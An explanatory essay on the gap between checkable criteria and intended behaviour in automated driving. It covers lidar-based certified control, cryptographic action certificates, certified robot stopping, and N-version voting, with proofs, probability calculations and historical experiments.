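# The specification gap in certified and voting driving systems

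## Certificates, votes and intended driving behaviour

An automated driving system combines sensors, computers and software to steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle in place of a person. Its engineers need evidence that the software's proposed actions are safe, and two techniques supply it while the car is moving. In one, the software attaches a certificate to each proposed action, giving evidence that a much smaller program can check. In the other, several separately made versions of the software work on the same task and the car follows the majority. Both techniques depend on a criterion, a stated property that the output has to meet. The specification gap is any difference between that criterion and what people want from the car.

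A car can meet its specification and still fail to stop for a thin pole. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) presents a certificate for cars based on lidar, a scanner that measures distance by bouncing laser light off things. The certificate shows that the lane ahead holds no obstacle above a set width and height within the car's stopping distance. Suppose a pole narrower than the set width stands in the lane, and the laser points land on either side of it. The certificate is valid, so the checking program accepts it and the car drives on. The car should have stopped, even though every sensor worked, the program has no bug and the certified statement is true.

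Jackson and colleagues concede that a valid certificate can exist even when there is "a tall but very skinny object" ahead. They add that the guarantee is still credible, because the property the program checked does hold. That property is weaker than the one a pedestrian or a passenger would have asked for.

A vote would not have helped. If three teams write obstacle detectors from one specification that excludes anything narrower than the set width, all three detectors ignore the pole and the vote to continue is unanimous. So for both certificates and votes, the questions are how much a pass establishes about the driving people wanted and how anyone can discover where the criterion falls short. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, which is mostly about code written by AI agents. They argue that even a formal proof that a program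 meets its requirements cannot guarantee that people will accept what the program does in use, since the requirements only approximate what those people want.

### From sensor readings to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. In a car approaching a van that has stopped half in its lane, the chain starts with the sensors. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras supply what only an image can show, such as the text of a sign or the colour of a traffic light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A localisation module then matches the readings against a map to work out exactly where the car is.

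The perception module uses the same readings to detect the van, classify it, and estimate its position and speed. The result is often an environment model, which, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), may consist of maps of free and occupied space. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. The planning module uses the forecast to produce a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point, that takes the car around the van or stops it behind the van. The control module then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

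An error in one module of this chain affects the modules after it. If the perception module leaves a pole out of the environment model, the planner can produce a trajectory that is correct for that model but runs through the pole.

Some manufacturers now replace most of the chain with a single neural network, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date this shift to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules. These end-to-end systems still have parts; *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, describes them as learned structure organised around a driving plan. Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that passes its own internal representations from part to part but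 also produces explicit objects, road layout and trajectories. These explicit outputs matter for safety because a checker can compare a trajectory with a speed limit or with the position of a van. It can check far less when the only output is a steering angle computed directly from camera pixels.

### The criterion and the certificate

Intended behaviour is what the people entitled to judge the driving would accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. Most of it stays unwritten. For example, people know without a rule that a car should stop for a pole. Krentsel and colleagues observe that this intent has no authoritative written form, because any part that somebody records becomes another requirement, which may be wrong like any other.

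A criterion has to be explicit enough for a program or a test to check whether it is met. "No obstacle wider than ten centimetres and taller than twenty within the stopping distance" would qualify (the figures are illustrative), but "drive sensibly around obstacles" would be too vague.

The idea of a certificate comes from the study of algorithms. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) define a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input *x* and returns both an output *y* and a witness *w*. A separate checker receives all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. Their first example is the problem of deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and its user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns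 the colouring if the answer is yes, or, if the answer is no, a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which two colours cannot alternate. Anyone can check either witness by going through the lines, without knowing how the program found it.

In a car, the input is the sensor readings and the output is a proposed action. The certificate in Jackson and colleagues' design contains the action (say, continue at the current speed), a selection of sensor readings, and sometimes an interpretation of them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main driving software can choose which ones to include but cannot forge any. The checker, which engineers call a monitor when it runs in the car, tests the certificate against the criterion. If the certificate fails, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

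This arrangement is useful because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In falling snow, some laser reflections come from snowflakes and some may come from a branch, and sorting them takes a fairly elaborate algorithm. Once the main software has removed the snow reflections, the monitor only has to confirm that the remaining points are far enough away and close enough together. Jackson and colleagues built such a system for a one-tenth-scale model car. Their monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller that prepared the certificates.

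A person can prove 32 lines of code correct, but proving a whole driving system correct is much harder, and the extra work is only part of the reason. A proof needs a specification, and much of perception has none. Developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can state briefly and exactly which images contain a pedestrian.

The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. In *Certified Control* it consists of the monitor, the sensors, and the low-level controls and actuators. The main perception and planning software lies outside it. If that software misreads the scene, it should fail to assemble a valid certificate, and the monitor will then block the action. This causes some unnecessary interventions. A bug in the main software can make the car brake on a clear road, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem where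 braking is itself risky. A smaller trusted base leaves fewer places where a bug could break the guarantee, but the guarantee still extends no further than the criterion, so the problem of the pole remains.

Cars on public roads already use looser checkers. Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and stops those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo says this layer is itself based on AI. It may well assess traffic better than a 32-line program, but it is much harder to prove correct, so the argument from a small trusted base does not apply to it.

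### Versions and voters

The second technique, N-version programming, starts from the fact that software does not wear out. Engineers protect a car or an aircraft against a burnt-out circuit by fitting two more of the same circuit, but three copies of one program contain the same bugs. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the alternative that his group at UCLA had been developing since 1975. Two or more teams write programs, called versions, from the same specification, without talking to each other and preferably with different algorithms, languages and tools. Engineers hope that when one version fails, the others do not share its fault and can mask it.

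A voter turns the versions' outputs into one decision. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a method in which the versions run in parallel on identical inputs and a voter collects their outputs. If these differ, the system uses the majority's output, on the assumption that it is correct. A majority requires at least three versions. With two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which version is at fault, so the system needs a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson give two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the slats and flaps disconnected itself when its two programs differed by more than a set amount, and a signalling system on the Swedish railways turned its lights red.

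BMW applied a related scheme to a production car. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the person behind the wheel looks elsewhere. In the paper's simplified account, three versions running in the car, called channels, rely on radar, camera and lidar respectively. Each channel tracks the objects ahead and checks that the car is keeping a safety distance, which grows with speed. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it, so a single channel cannot prevent a stop by missing a pedestrian or cause one by reporting an object that isn't there. In the real car's slightly more complicated design, the car switches to a fallback trajectory when two safety constraints, each computed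 from a different sensor, are violated.

Werling and colleagues also work through an example of what voting can buy. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the chances of a miss as *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is

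*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. To support the same figure by testing the whole car as a sealed box, engineers would need around 100,000 successful stops with no failure, a hundred times as much data.

That calculation assumes that failures are independent. If fog or a shared error in the training data makes two sensors fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure, the true figure is worse. Experiments have tested how far separately written programs fail independently. But the formula also leaves out the possibility that all three channels work perfectly and the specified safety distance is wrong. The voter can only compare the outputs with each other, so it cannot detect this error. Avizienis warned that inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions in a common specification tend to push otherwise independent software teams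 toward related faults.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its criterion, from validation, which checks whether the criterion is the right one. The car that hits the pole passes verification but fails validation. A training presentation by Quality Improvement Consultants, citing a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, gives the usual mnemonic: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

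The industry distinguishes verification from validation less neatly. In BMW's framework, as Werling and colleagues present it, verification confirms that the hardware and software carry out the detailed safety requirements. Validation confirms that those requirements achieve the top-level ones, such as avoiding a collision with a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. This is demanding, but the top-level requirements are themselves a written list, and Werling and colleagues say that no method they know of can claim to find every hazard that belongs on it. A car validated in this sense can therefore still meet a situation that nobody listed.

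Werling and colleagues illustrate the problem with potholes. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics and software, starts from a safe description of the intended function and looks for departures from it. If the description requires the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, engineers will analyse what happens when it fails to do so. If the description doesn't mention road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the process produces neither a safety requirement nor a mechanism to prevent it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, does address whether the intended function is safe. Werling and colleagues remark more generally that a significant share of software faults come from poor or incorrect specifications rather than coding errors, though they give no count.

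### Two meanings of "certified"

So far, "certificate" has meant evidence checked by a program. In the car trade and the press, "certified" more often means approved by an authority, and the two meanings have little in common.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show through simulation, track tests and road trials that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles in use. In minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, a representative of the car makers' association OICA welcomes the drafts as the "ADS [automated driving system] certification basis". Japan's representative explains in the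 same minutes that the drafts rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. Under the procedure quoted in a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the UN Regulation takes effect on the date set in its text, and only for the countries that have neither objected to it nor opted out of applying it on that date.

An approval of this kind covers a type of vehicle and the organisation behind it, and people grant it after judging a large body of evidence. A certificate in *Certified Control* covers one action at one moment, and a program accepts or rejects it. A car can have either without the other. The UN rules also set a different kind of standard, requiring an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is much closer to what people want from the car than a minimum obstacle width is,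 though no 32-line program could check it.

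## What an accepted certificate proves

When a checker accepts a certificate, it confirms that an input and an output satisfy a relation that someone wrote down beforehand. McConnell and colleagues express this relation as two conditions. The precondition φ(*x*) describes the inputs the program has to handle, and the postcondition ψ(*x*, *y*) defines what makes *y* a correct output for *x*. Testing ψ directly may be slow or difficult, so the designer also chooses a witness predicate W(*x*, *y*, *w*) that is easy to test given a witness *w*. The checker tests W and accepts if it holds.

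Two things have to be true before acceptance shows that the output is correct, and Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, prove them separately. The checker itself has to be correct: for every input that satisfies φ, it must halt, accept if W holds and reject if W does not. And the predicate needs the witness property:

φ(*x*) and W(*x*, *y*, *w*) together imply ψ(*x*, *y*).

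In their example, a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 35 and 21 is 7, and supplies the numbers −1 and 2 as its witness. The checker confirms that 7 divides both inputs and that 7 = (−1 × 35) + (2 × 21). Any number that divides both 35 and 21 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 7 and cannot be larger than 7.

Here ψ is exactly what the user wanted, but in other cases it may not be. McConnell and colleagues warn that a checker for a sorting program must confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Without the second test, a program could return an empty list every time and pass. It would be correct for the relation in the checker, but that relation would not be sorting.

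The precondition matters just as much. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, and if the number is missing, the witness is a pair of neighbouring entries that it would fall between. When searching for 5 in the unsorted list 3, 8, 5, it reports that 5 is absent and returns the neighbours 3 and 8 as the witness. The witness passes its test because 5 lies between 3 and 8, but the certificate guarantees a correct answer only for sorted lists, and here the answer is wrong.

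Short checkers can contain mistakes too. LEDA, an algorithm library whose developers adopted certification after releasing some faulty programs, includes a checker for matchings, which are sets of lines in a network that share no endpoints. The checker has 26 lines of code, compared with 280 for the program it checks, and LEDA's developers had assumed that anyone could write something so simple correctly. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove it correct, they found that it never tested whether the lines in the proposed matching belonged to the network. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes later machine-checked proofs for checkers of matchings and two other network properties. Writing a checker can also expose vagueness in the specification. McConnell and colleagues report that an early LEDA program for analysing networks relied on an unstated assumption that no point stood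 alone, which its developers noticed only when they designed the checker.

### The lidar certificate

*Certified Control* applies this scheme to a car whose main controller proposes to continue ahead. Jackson and colleagues wanted a monitor that was small enough to verify, intervened only when necessary, and prevented collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a monitor that interprets the sensor data itself cannot meet all three goals. For example, a monitor might stop the car whenever more than a fixed share of the laser points falls within a critical distance. A low threshold would let snow stop the car on an empty road, while a high one would miss a motorcycle that covers only a few points. Certified control avoids this choice by leaving the main controller to distinguish snow from obstacles.

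The certificate contains the lidar points the controller kept, arranged in horizontal rows. Each point has forward, sideways and upward coordinates, measured in metres from the scanner. The certificate also states a nominal height for each row, the car's stopping distance *D*, and the edges of an upright rectangle representing the lane's cross-section. It limits the spacing between neighbouring points in a row, the spacing between rows, and how far a point may deviate from its row's nominal height.

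The points lie at different distances, so the monitor projects each onto an upright plane at distance *D*. A point *f* metres ahead and *s* metres to the side lands on the plane at *s* × *D*/*f*, which is where the laser beam crossed it. The monitor then applies six rules and accepts the certificate only if all of them hold.

| Rule | What the monitor tests |
|---|---|
| Distance | Every point is at least *D* ahead of the scanner |
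| Horizontal density | Neighbouring projected points in a row are no farther apart than the horizontal limit |
| Horizontal spread | Each row reaches from the left edge of the lane to the right edge |
| Row height | Every projected point is within the allowed deviation of its row's nominal height |
| Row separation | Neighbouring row heights differ by no more than the vertical limit |
| Vertical spread | The rows reach from the top of the rectangle to the bottom |

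The experimental system did not include the signatures meant to stop the controller from forging points. Jackson and colleagues only timed several ways of adding them. A method that uses a secret shared by the scanner and the monitor signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. RSA, a widely used public-key method, took about half a second.

Another weakness of the published monitor is that it takes the stopping distance, lane edges and spacing limits from the certificate without comparing them with its own values. A faulty controller that supplied a stopping distance of one metre, or a spacing limit of five metres, could get a valid certificate for driving into a wall. Engineers could fix part of this by storing the spacing limits in the monitor. Calculating the stopping distance requires a trustworthy speed reading, which the model car could not provide, so Jackson and colleagues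 assumed that it was always travelling at top speed. The lane edges need their own certificate. The team designed one that is checked by comparing proposed lane lines with a camera image, but had not verified the checking code.

### Why the rules exclude large obstacles

The argument that these rules exclude an obstacle depends on what Jackson and colleagues call the line segment lemma. Suppose points *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁ lie along a line in order from left to right, with *x*₀ within δ of the left edge, *x*ₙ₋₁ within δ of the right edge, and neighbouring points at most δ apart. Then every segment longer than δ that lies between the edges contains at least one of the points.

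To prove it, let the segment run from *a* to *b*, with *b* − *a* > δ.

- If *a* lies at or before *x*₀, then *x*₀ is at most δ beyond the left edge and so less than δ beyond *a*. The segment therefore reaches past *x*₀ and contains it.
- If *b* lies at or beyond *x*ₙ₋₁, the same argument from the right edge shows that the segment contains *x*ₙ₋₁.
- Otherwise *a* falls between two neighbours, *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ₊₁. These are at most δ apart, so *x*ᵢ₊₁ is at most δ beyond *a*, and the segment contains it.

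Seen from the scanner, an obstacle closer than *D* would cast a shadow on the plane. If the shadow is wider than the horizontal limit and tall enough to cover part of a row, then by the lemma, one of the row's projected points lies inside it. But the beam that produced this point would have hit the obstacle and returned a distance shorter than *D*, which the distance rule forbids. So there is no such obstacle, provided that obstacles block laser light, which a sheet of clear glass might not do.

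Jackson and colleagues conclude that the lane contains no obstacle within *D* that is both wider than the horizontal limit and taller than the vertical limit plus one row deviation. This height bound is slightly too low. The points in one row can all lie above that row's nominal height while the points in the row beneath all lie below theirs, so the gap between the rows can be as large as the vertical limit plus two deviations. With a vertical limit of 0.20 metres and a deviation of 0.05, an obstacle 0.28 metres tall just inside the stopping distance could fit into a gap of 0.30, although the stated property rules out anything taller than 0.25. Adding the second deviation to the bound corrects the argument. The team used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check the lemma for every number of points from 3 to 99, but the lemma concerns points on a line. They did not use Z3 to check the step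 from a line to a grid of rows, where the error occurred.

Jackson and colleagues wrote the code proof by hand, annotating the monitor's 32 lines with what must be true at each stage. The proof covers a tidier version of the monitor than the one that drove the car. The earlier monitor sorted the points and worked out the row heights. Moving that work to the controller removed Python's built-in sorting function from the trusted base and, they say, left the system's behaviour unchanged. Of the 2,162 lines on the controller's side, 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 generate the certificate. The ratio of nearly 70 to 1 between controller and monitor code depends on counting those libraries, though they would also have been in the trusted base if the monitor had filtered snow in the same way.

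The tests on the one-tenth-scale car used falling confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The controller removed the confetti with a filter that discards points with unusually few neighbours, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead. The team then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded the points on the cables. This left holes in the rows wider than the limit, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The scheme can therefore tolerate snow and catch a controller that overlooks a branch, but these tests could not show how often it would get either wrong on a real road.

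### From the certified property to safe driving

An accepted certificate shows that an action is safe only if three things are true: the code applies the rules, the rules imply the stated property, and the stated property implies that driving on is safe. Jackson and colleagues proved that the code applies the rules and, apart from the missing deviation, that the rules exclude obstacles above a certain size. Alkassar and colleagues require the same two proofs of any certifying program. Nobody proved that driving on is safe whenever the property holds, and cases where it isn't safe are easy to find.

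An illustrative certificate has spacing limits of 0.20 metres in both directions, no row deviation and a stopping distance of 30 metres. A pole 0.10 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall stands in the lane, 25 metres ahead. Its shadow on the plane is 0.10 × 30/25 = 0.12 metres wide, so it fits between neighbouring points in every row. The scanner may well have hit the pole a few times. If the controller classifies those reflections as snow and omits them, the remaining points still satisfy all six rules, and the monitor accepts the certificate.

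The shadow widens as the car approaches. When the pole is 15 metres away, the shadow is 0.20 metres wide, and no valid certificate can exist once the pole is any closer. The monitor will then brake, but the car has 15 metres left and needs 30 to stop. With constant braking and no reaction time, it hits the pole at about 70% of its original speed. In general, an obstacle of width *w* can be missed until it is *wD*/δ away, where δ is the horizontal limit. For a pole two centimetres thick, that is three metres.

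A plank 0.10 metres high, fixed across the full width of the lane, can go undetected in the same way if it lies between two scan rows. Jackson and colleagues consider thin horizontal obstacles the harder problem. Their scanner sweeps at fixed vertical angles, so the gaps between rows widen with distance and the controller cannot narrow them.

They also point out that a paper bag could hide the same laser points as a falling rock, so the monitor cannot tell them apart. If it stops the car for a bag, it makes a false rejection, because driving on would have been acceptable. If it lets the car continue towards the pole, it makes a false acceptance. Lowering the spacing limits would reduce false acceptances but also make the car stop for smaller pieces of litter.

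Besides omitting size, the property describes the lane at only one instant, and the monitor checks each certificate independently of the ones before it. A child on the pavement who is about to run into the road is outside the rectangle, so doesn't affect the result. Jackson and colleagues suggest that later certificates could use richer criteria from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances from other road users.

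### Credibility and strength

Logically, Jackson and colleagues are right that such limits weaken the property without making it less credible. A proof about obstacles wider than 0.20 metres is sound even though it leaves out narrower ones, and an engineer who knows the limit can plan for it. Even the mistake about row deviations supports their argument, because anyone can find it on paper and correct it, which nobody can do with a neural network's learned representation of an obstacle.

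But they set out to establish more than a credible property, and present the trusted base as ensuring the safety of the whole system. To get from the property to that claim, one has to assume that narrow obstacles are rare, that they do little damage, or that another part of the car will detect them. Any of these may be true, but they are claims about roads and cars, and the proof provides no evidence for them.

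They also argue that the limits belong to this certificate and not to certified control in general. If a designer invents a way to detect more kinds of obstacle, the reasons why it works should translate into a new certificate, and if they don't, that casts some doubt on the invention. This is convincing for poles and planks, where the reasons are geometrical, but less so for the bag and the rock. People tell them apart by their appearance, and so can a trained neural network, but nobody can briefly specify what such a network should compute. The designer is left with either a certificate that doesn't distinguish a bag from a rock, or a classifier that usually does but whose answers a 32-line program cannot check. If the two are combined, someone still has to decide which one prevails when they disagree.

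### Cryptographic certificates of validity

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes certificates for AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf by approving invoices, deploying code or moving a robot. Before acting, the agent must supply a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The recipient can check the proof without repeating the agent's computation or seeing its private data.

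The method turns logic into arithmetic. A true statement gets the value zero and a false one gets a positive value. The statement *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is zero only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, since a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero, and "or" becomes multiplication, since a product is zero if any factor is. For example, "*a* = 3 and *b* = 5" becomes (*a* − 3)² + (*b* − 5)². A compiler translates the whole policy into constraints of this sort, and the proof shows that the agent knows some private values *w* for which

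R(*p*, *w*) = 0,

where *p* is the public data about the action and R is the compiled policy.

If the cryptography is sound, an accepted proof establishes this equation with a very small chance of error. Gabbay notes that it does not show that the compiler is free of bugs, that the cryptographic parameters were set up properly or that the policy was wise. He calls the difference between the formal policy and the safety, legal or ethical requirements behind it the specification gap, and says that it "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". His paper presents a design with worked mathematics, and the implementation is still under way.

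Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026), in *Hermes' Seal*, built a working version for cars. Three of the four authors are at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their main example, a car proves to others nearby that it is keeping a safe distance from a stop sign, without revealing its speed or exact position. The required distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second covers 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.2 metres while braking, so it needs 25.6 metres. On a computer with a consumer graphics card, producing the proof took 8 milliseconds and checking it took 1. Proofs that cover an entire image-recognition network take far longer; Hasan and colleagues cite 20 to 30 seconds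 for one older network. They get their speed by proving only a small condition on the network's outputs.

The written policy in *Hermes' Seal* returns SAFE only if the car has detected the sign with enough confidence *and* is far enough away from it. The circuit, which is the set of equations that the proof covers, instead returns SAFE if the car has *not* detected the sign with enough confidence *or* is far enough away. A comment in the published listing calls an undetected sign "effectively safe". A car that barely registers the sign can therefore produce a valid proof of SAFE however close it is. The cryptography works correctly, but the policy was mistranslated into equations, a step that Gabbay's compiler would have to get right. The error also undermines one use that Hasan and colleagues suggest, in which the police or roadside equipment would use the proof to confirm that the car's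 perception meets a required level of confidence.

An accepted certificate also doesn't prove that its inputs were true. The published circuit compares a required distance with a current distance. It takes both as inputs and doesn't calculate them from the car's private speed and position, although Hasan and colleagues write that it encodes the distance formula. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't verify its inputs. A dishonest perception system could supply false numbers that pass the check, and the proof doesn't show that any neural network processed real sensor data. They propose secure hardware as a future fix. Jackson and colleagues address the same problem at the sensor with signed readings, though their experiments left the signatures out.

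In a second example, Hasan and colleagues have a car prove how well its perception system scores on a set of test images. The system has to reach set levels of accuracy and find every object marked safety-critical. In their trial with five images, 15 of the system's 16 detections were right, but it found only four of the five critical objects, so the proof correctly showed a failure. A pass would establish that the submitted detections met the thresholds on those images. The right answers are public and nothing shows where the detections came from, so a car could pass by submitting those answers.

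### Certified stopping for robots

A certificate can also cover a whole manoeuvre, including where it ends. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) considers robots that must pass through a tight doorway, turn and stop in a particular place. The planner proposes a sequence of movements together with a certificate. The checker accepts only if, for every starting position and every disturbance within stated bounds, the robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles, it can brake safely wherever it is allowed to brake, and it finally stops inside the goal. This certificate is considerably stronger than the lidar certificate, which covers one decision to keep going.

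The stronger conclusion requires more assumptions. The map must include all the space that obstacles occupy for as long as the plan remains valid. The robot's steering errors, delays and braking must stay within their declared bounds, the model of its body must be at least as large as the actual body, and the checker's arithmetic must be sound. Zheng and colleagues tested their implementation by replaying certificates and inspecting the geometry, but they have no machine-checked proof of the checker. In the terms used for the lidar certificate, testing supports the step from the code to the rules.

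Zheng and colleagues ran the planner on simulated tasks derived from floor plans, with a rectangular robot measuring 0.90 by 0.62 metres. Given 15 seconds and a goal tolerance of five centimetres, it certified 61 of 139 tasks. The best result from an existing route planner, after its routes were converted for the same checker, was 13 certificates, although it had found routes for 119 of the tasks. A rejection leaves the task unresolved, as Zheng and colleagues put it, and doesn't show that the route is dangerous. A safe route may not fit the kinds of movement the checker supports, or the time may run out before the evidence can be constructed. Even so, a car that can justify fewer than half of its manoeuvres in traffic will spend much of its time stopping.

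An accepted certificate also applies only to the controller it describes. In further simulations, a different controller followed routes taken from the certificates, without the full instructions for carrying out each movement. In 140 runs with disturbances on the floor-plan tasks, it stopped correctly in the goal 88 times and collided twice. Nobody had shown that this controller stayed within the certified bounds, so the collisions don't contradict the theorem. But they do show that a valid certificate gives little assurance if a later engineering change breaks one of its assumptions.

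One response is to keep testing those assumptions while the machine is running. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for barrier certificates, mathematical functions that separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, provided the system moves as the certificate assumes. When the function is learned from data, that assumption may fail in new conditions. The method monitors the system's movements and raises an alarm when they provide statistical evidence against the assumption. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on the rate of false alarms holds whenever the operator chooses to stop and look. Engineers can use the movements that triggered an alarm to correct the certificate. The method does not check the certificate's division into safe and unsafe states, so if the designers classed driving into a thin pole as safe, the system could hit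 one without violating the conditions that the monitor tests.

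## What agreement between several versions proves

A certificate gives a reason for accepting one particular output, but a vote doesn't. When two of three versions call for braking, the voter passes the command on without any evidence about the road. This design relies on separately written programs being unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. How much agreement proves therefore depends on how often versions make mistakes together.

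### The voting arithmetic

Suppose three versions answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, and each is wrong with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three with probability *p*³. A two-out-of-three vote therefore gives the wrong answer with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

This is the formula from BMW's pedestrian example with all three probabilities equal. With *p* = 0.01, the vote is wrong 0.0298% of the time, less than one-thirtieth as often as a single version.

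Now suppose the specification is wrong in 0.1% of situations, perhaps because it leaves out thin poles, and every version follows it faithfully in those situations. The versions then agree on the wrong answer, and the vote's total error becomes 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000298), or about 0.13%.

| Number of versions | Vote's error if the specification is right | Vote's error if it is wrong in 0.1% of situations |
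|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.099% |
| 3 | 0.0298% | 0.1298% |
| 5 | 0.0010% | 0.1010% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.1000% |

Adding more versions reduces only the errors on which the versions can differ, so it cannot bring the total error rate below 0.1%. With three versions, errors in the specification already make up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

Driving systems have very low target error rates, so this limit matters even if the shared fault is rare. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, uses voting to reduce testing, as in BMW's example, but with a much stricter target of one error in a billion. If three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and their errors are nearly independent, engineers need around 100,000 examples to test each subsystem, instead of around a billion to test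 the whole system.

If all three subsystems shared a fault that affected one situation in a hundred million, they would fail together ten times as often as the target allows. A test with 100,000 examples would have only about one chance in a thousand of including such a situation. Tests of this size can measure how often each subsystem fails, but they provide very little evidence of how often all three fail together.

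### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The programs had to decide whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat by testing 15 geometric conditions on a set of radar points and combining the results. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

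*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that six of the programs in the experiment never failed. The failures of the others overlapped far more than chance would predict. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its recent successor, reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently.

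Programmers can fail together in this way without copying each other or even making the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one situation in ten is hard, and each version independently gets 10% of the hard ones wrong and none of the easy ones. Each version is then wrong 1% of the time. But the vote is wrong in 2.8% of the hard situations, and so in 0.28% of all situations, more than nine times the figure the formula gives for *p* = 0.01. In a car, the hard situations might involve low sun or heavy spray.

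Bishop traces this explanation to a 1985 analysis by Eckhardt and Lee. Littlewood and Miller later showed that the effect can reverse when two teams work so differently that they find different inputs hard. Their programs then fail together less often than independent programs would. Bishop's group observed both patterns when they switched faults on and off in a set of reactor protection programs. In some pairs of faults, one always produced a wrong "1" and the other a wrong "0", so the two programs could never be wrong at once.

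The missile task may also have exaggerated the problem. Many of its conditions are true if any group of radar points meets them, so a program that misjudges one group gives a wrong answer only when no other group settles the question. This happens on the same inputs for every program, so unrelated mistakes show up together. Bishop calculates that this effect could make joint failures ten or a hundred times more frequent, and calls the task "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. But he also describes a NASA experiment on aircraft navigation sensors where the effect could play little part, and an average set of three programs there still failed only four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, with fewer common faults and much stricter acceptance tests, the factor was about 13.

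Knight and Leveson attributed the shared failures to the programmers and not to the specification, which had been reviewed independently and used in an earlier experiment. Other experiments of the period traced failures to the specification instead. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. According to Bishop, every fault that remained when their programs ran side by side came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of those faults appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently. Two appeared in two programs, which is enough to win a vote among three versions.

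### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming was expensive because a company had to pay several teams to do the same job. AI coding agents, which write and test software from a written description, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

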